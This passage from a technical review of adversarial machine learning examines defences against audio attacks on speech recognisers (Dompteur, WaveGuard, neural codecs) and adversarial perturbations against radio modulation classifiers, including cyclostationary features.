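| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Removing only inaudible sounds (Φ = 0) stopped none of the attacks, but it forced the attacker to use about 3.4 times as much power as the hidden attack on Kaldi. The paper's headline figure, an average of 24.33 decibels of added noise, is the difference between the hidden attack and the attack at Φ = 12, and the Φ = 12 result is based on two successful examples. When the attacker started from music instead of speech, Φ = 0 gave no benefit by this measure. All 50 attacks succeeded, with an average ratio of 26.35 decibels, compared with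 23.26 for the unhidden attack on Kaldi.

The filter can't guarantee that a successful perturbation is audible. Suppose a component of the speech is 20 decibels above its threshold, so its amplitude is ten times the threshold's. The filter would delete a perturbation just below the threshold if it occurred alone, but adding that perturbation to the component raises the level by up to 0.8 decibels, and the filter lets the sum through. An attacker can make many such changes to sounds already in the speech.

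Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore ran a listening test with 355 people, who rated the sound quality of six versions of each recording: the original, a deliberately noisy version, an attack on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur at three values of Φ. Which version they heard explained about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers conclude that listeners can clearly hear the attacks on Dompteur. That statistic covers all six versions, so it doesn't show how large the difference is at Φ = 0. Participants could also compare each version with the original, but someone who overhears an attack can't. Even someone who hears the noise may not realise that it contains a command.

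The low success rates at high Φ could also partly reflect a weak attack. The attack's gradient is zero for every component the filter deletes, so it can't guide the search to raise such a component above the threshold, which would restore it. MeanSparse hid gradients in the same way. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step size and 43 with the largest, which suggests that the search often got stuck. A BPDA attack that keeps a gradient for the deleted components would be a better test, and Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other attacks might succeed.

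The experiments with the frequency limits alone match the eight-band example. Narrowing the range from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–5,000 Hz left the attack successful on 18 of 20 recordings and barely changed the signal-to-noise ratio, from 7.82 to 7.55 decibels, because the attacker moved the perturbation inside the remaining band. Narrowing the range further, to 300–3,000 Hz, reduced the successes to 11 but raised the word error rate to 6.40%.

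### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used audio processing to detect attacks instead of removing them. It transcribes a recording before and after processing and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. The idea is that processing hardly affects normal speech but often disrupts a finely tuned perturbation.

The defences tested included filtering, rounding the samples (quantisation) and reducing the sampling rate, along with two methods designed for speech. The Mel method keeps only the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, where people hear differences better. It then reconstructs a recording from those strengths. Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the vocal tract by predicting each sample from the 20 before it. For every 200 samples, it keeps about 20 prediction weights and replaces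 the rest of the information with noise.

All five methods detected at least 95% of targeted attacks not designed to evade the defence. For the adaptive attack, Hussain and colleagues searched for a perturbation that made both transcripts match a chosen phrase. Sample values in their recordings range from −32,768 to 32,767. Half the test recordings were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

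| Processing | Largest change to a sample | Loudness relative to speech | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 50.0% |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 50.0% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 50.0% |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 86.0% |
| Mel | 500 | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 50.0% |
| Mel | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 50.0% |

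For comparison, the background noise in a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking. An attacker needed hardly any extra perturbation to defeat filtering, but had to make the perturbation clearly audible to defeat the two speech-based methods completely. Of the results for these defences, this is the best evidence that using knowledge of speech can force an attacker to make a noticeable change.

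This evidence still comes from only one attack. At a limit of 500, that attack produced the chosen phrase in only 34% of the unprocessed recordings for the Mel method and 43% for LPC, and never after processing. Hussain and colleagues found that BPDA with the identity function didn't work on these methods, so they wrote differentiable versions of them. An attack that used a better approximation might need less noise. They also tested the adaptive attack only with chosen phrases. Preventing correct recognition is easier than producing a chosen phrase, and attacks with that aim were harder to detect even when they weren't designed to evade the defence, with detection accuracies between 83% and 92%.

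### Later tests of audio processing

In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 kinds of processing on systems that identify who is speaking. Most, including several earlier defences, became ineffective under adaptive attacks. Some forms of speech compression resisted BPDA, which had defeated JPEG compression for images. The best defence combined adversarial training with compression of the features that the system extracts from speech. Its accuracy under a full-knowledge attack was 13.62% higher than with adversarial training alone. Other combinations did not necessarily help, as with thermometer encoding.

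A defence may resist BPDA only because the identity function approximates it poorly. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) examined this possibility for neural codecs, which are networks that compress audio. A codec describes each moment of sound by the closest entry in a learned list, then the remainder by the closest entry in a second list, and so on. Using fewer lists compresses the audio more.

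They first used PGD on the recogniser alone, changing each sample by at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives word error rates for two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0:

| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Attacked | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attacked, then MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attacked, then Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attacked, then the Mimi codec | 8.94% | 5.17% |

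MP3 and Opus compression degraded wav2vec 2.0's performance more than the attack did. The neural codecs worked well as defences, and a moderate number of codebooks seemed best because it removed much of the perturbation but kept the speech.

That advantage largely disappeared under an attack designed for the codec. Prescott and colleagues replaced each choice of the closest entry with a weighted average of all the entries, giving closer ones more weight. The average provides a useful gradient, and they gradually sharpened the weights until it was close to the codec's real choice. BPDA, which treats the codec as the identity, had made the codecs look more robust than they were. Prescott and colleagues used the same settings for every codec, so a better-tuned attack could do more damage.

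Diffusion purification has also been applied to audio. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* reports robust accuracy about 10 points above adversarial training's 71% under ℓ∞ attacks that use full gradients. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023), in *Mel frequency spectral domain defenses against adversarial attacks on speech recognition systems*, instead add noise to the Mel representation before reconstructing the sound, and report competitive robustness to white-box attacks.

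An attack can also make changes that resemble speech instead of noise, which a filter that keeps speech will tend to keep too. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) does this by altering a network's internal representation of speech and synthesising a new recording from it, so the changes aren't bound by the usual limit on each sample. Attacks developed on a small Whisper model raised other recognisers' word error rates by 26.6 points more than the best earlier attack, and by 36.2 points more against defences based on training.

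*MUTE* (2026) reports a related result with the roles reversed. It adds perturbations to people's recordings to stop others from using them to generate fake talking-head videos, so the attacker is the one trying to remove the perturbation. Four removal methods were no more effective when focused on 80–7,600 Hz, the band containing the perturbation, since knowing the band helps little when the speech occupies it too.

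### Recognising how a radio signal carries data

A radio transmitter sends data by changing a carrier wave in steps called symbols. Each symbol has an amplitude and a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. Engineers draw the symbol as a point in a plane, with the amplitude as its distance from the centre and the phase as its angle. The modulation scheme 2-PSK uses two opposite points, 4-PSK uses four points spaced 90 degrees apart, and 16-QAM uses a grid of sixteen. Modulation recognition means identifying the scheme from the received signal alone.

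Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a convolutional network that distinguishes 11 modulation schemes. The network takes 128 samples of the raw signal as input, each a pair of numbers. For each wrong class, they computed one gradient and searched along it for the smallest change that caused a misclassification. They then used the smallest of these changes.

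A perturbation as strong as the receiver's ordinary noise made the network misclassify every signal at all three noise levels tested. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still lowered accuracy considerably. A perturbation is considered imperceptible here if it is no stronger than the noise, a different standard from the one for images. If the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, such a perturbation can have a tenth of the signal's power, or about 32% of its amplitude.

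That attack requires knowing the signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also made a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any signal. They computed it from the main direction shared by the gradients of many signals. With a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than random noise of the same power. A pattern made for a different network and shifted randomly in time worked nearly as well, so the attacker doesn't need the network's weights or exact timing.

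These were simulations that added the perturbation directly to the received signal. A real attacker's transmission would first pass through the air, where reflections change its strength and phase. Later work, such as *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), accounts for these changes.

### The rhythms of a modulated signal

Long before anyone used neural networks for this task, engineers designed features from their knowledge of each scheme. Data may be random, but symbols arrive at a fixed rate, so the signal's statistics repeat at that rate. Signals with this property are cyclostationary. To test for a rhythm α in a signal x, a receiver can calculate

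average over t of x(t + τ) · x*(t) · exp(−2πiαt),

where τ is a short delay and x* is the complex conjugate of x. For noise whose statistics don't change over time, the average tends to zero at every α except zero. For a modulated signal, it can stay well above zero at the symbol rate.

A receiver can also identify the modulation scheme from powers of the signal. The symbols of 2-PSK are +1 and −1, so their squares are both 1. The symbols of 4-PSK are 1, i, −1 and −i, so their squares average zero and their fourth powers are all 1. *Intelligent Receivers for Electronic Warfare Applications* (2020) uses averages like these after multiplying each symbol by the conjugate of the previous one to allow for an error in the carrier frequency.

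*Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (2016) used 32 features of this general kind as the baseline for networks given raw samples. *Spectrum Sensing and Signal Identification with Deep Learning* (2020) combines the two approaches by giving a network a map of the signal's periodic patterns.

The case for cyclostationary features is based on their performance in noise and changing channels. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) describes them as highly robust when noise is strong, and *Reverse Engineering of Communications Networks* (2017) describes them as suitable for fading channels, where the signal's strength varies. Simpler features based on amplitude and phase tend to fail in such conditions, according to *Robust and Fast Automatic Modulation Classification with CNN under Multipath Fading Channels* (2019). But noise and fading, unlike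 adversarial perturbations, are not designed to fool a classifier, so success in those conditions is not evidence of robustness to attack.

An attacker's perturbation can affect a receiver much more than random noise of the same power. Suppose a receiver scales the power of 1,000 symbols to 1, averages their squares, and classifies the signal as 2-PSK if the average is above one half. If the signal is actually 4-PSK, an attacker who knows every symbol can lengthen the horizontal ones (1 and −1) by 27% and shorten the vertical ones (i and −i) by 27%. This perturbation has about 7% of the signal's power and raises the average from 0 to just above one half. Random noise of that power typically moves the average by only about 0.01.

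Further knowledge of the signal makes the attack harder. All PSK symbols have the same amplitude, and if the receiver also checked for this, the attacker would have to rotate the vertical symbols by 45 degrees, which takes 29% of the signal's power. An attacker who doesn't know the symbols needs much more power, because a pattern unrelated to the data mostly cancels when the receiver averages. Only the pattern's own square remains, and it reaches one half only when the pattern is as powerful as the signal.

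Features of this kind may resist universal perturbations much better than a network fed raw samples, but a small coordinated change can still defeat a simple version of them. An adaptive test is needed to find out whether this holds for a full classifier, and showing robustness to noise is not enough. The features consist mainly of products and averages, so PGD can compute gradients through them without BPDA. A fair test would attack the features and the classifier together and pass the perturbation through a realistic channel, with separate results for attackers who know the transmitted data and those who don't.
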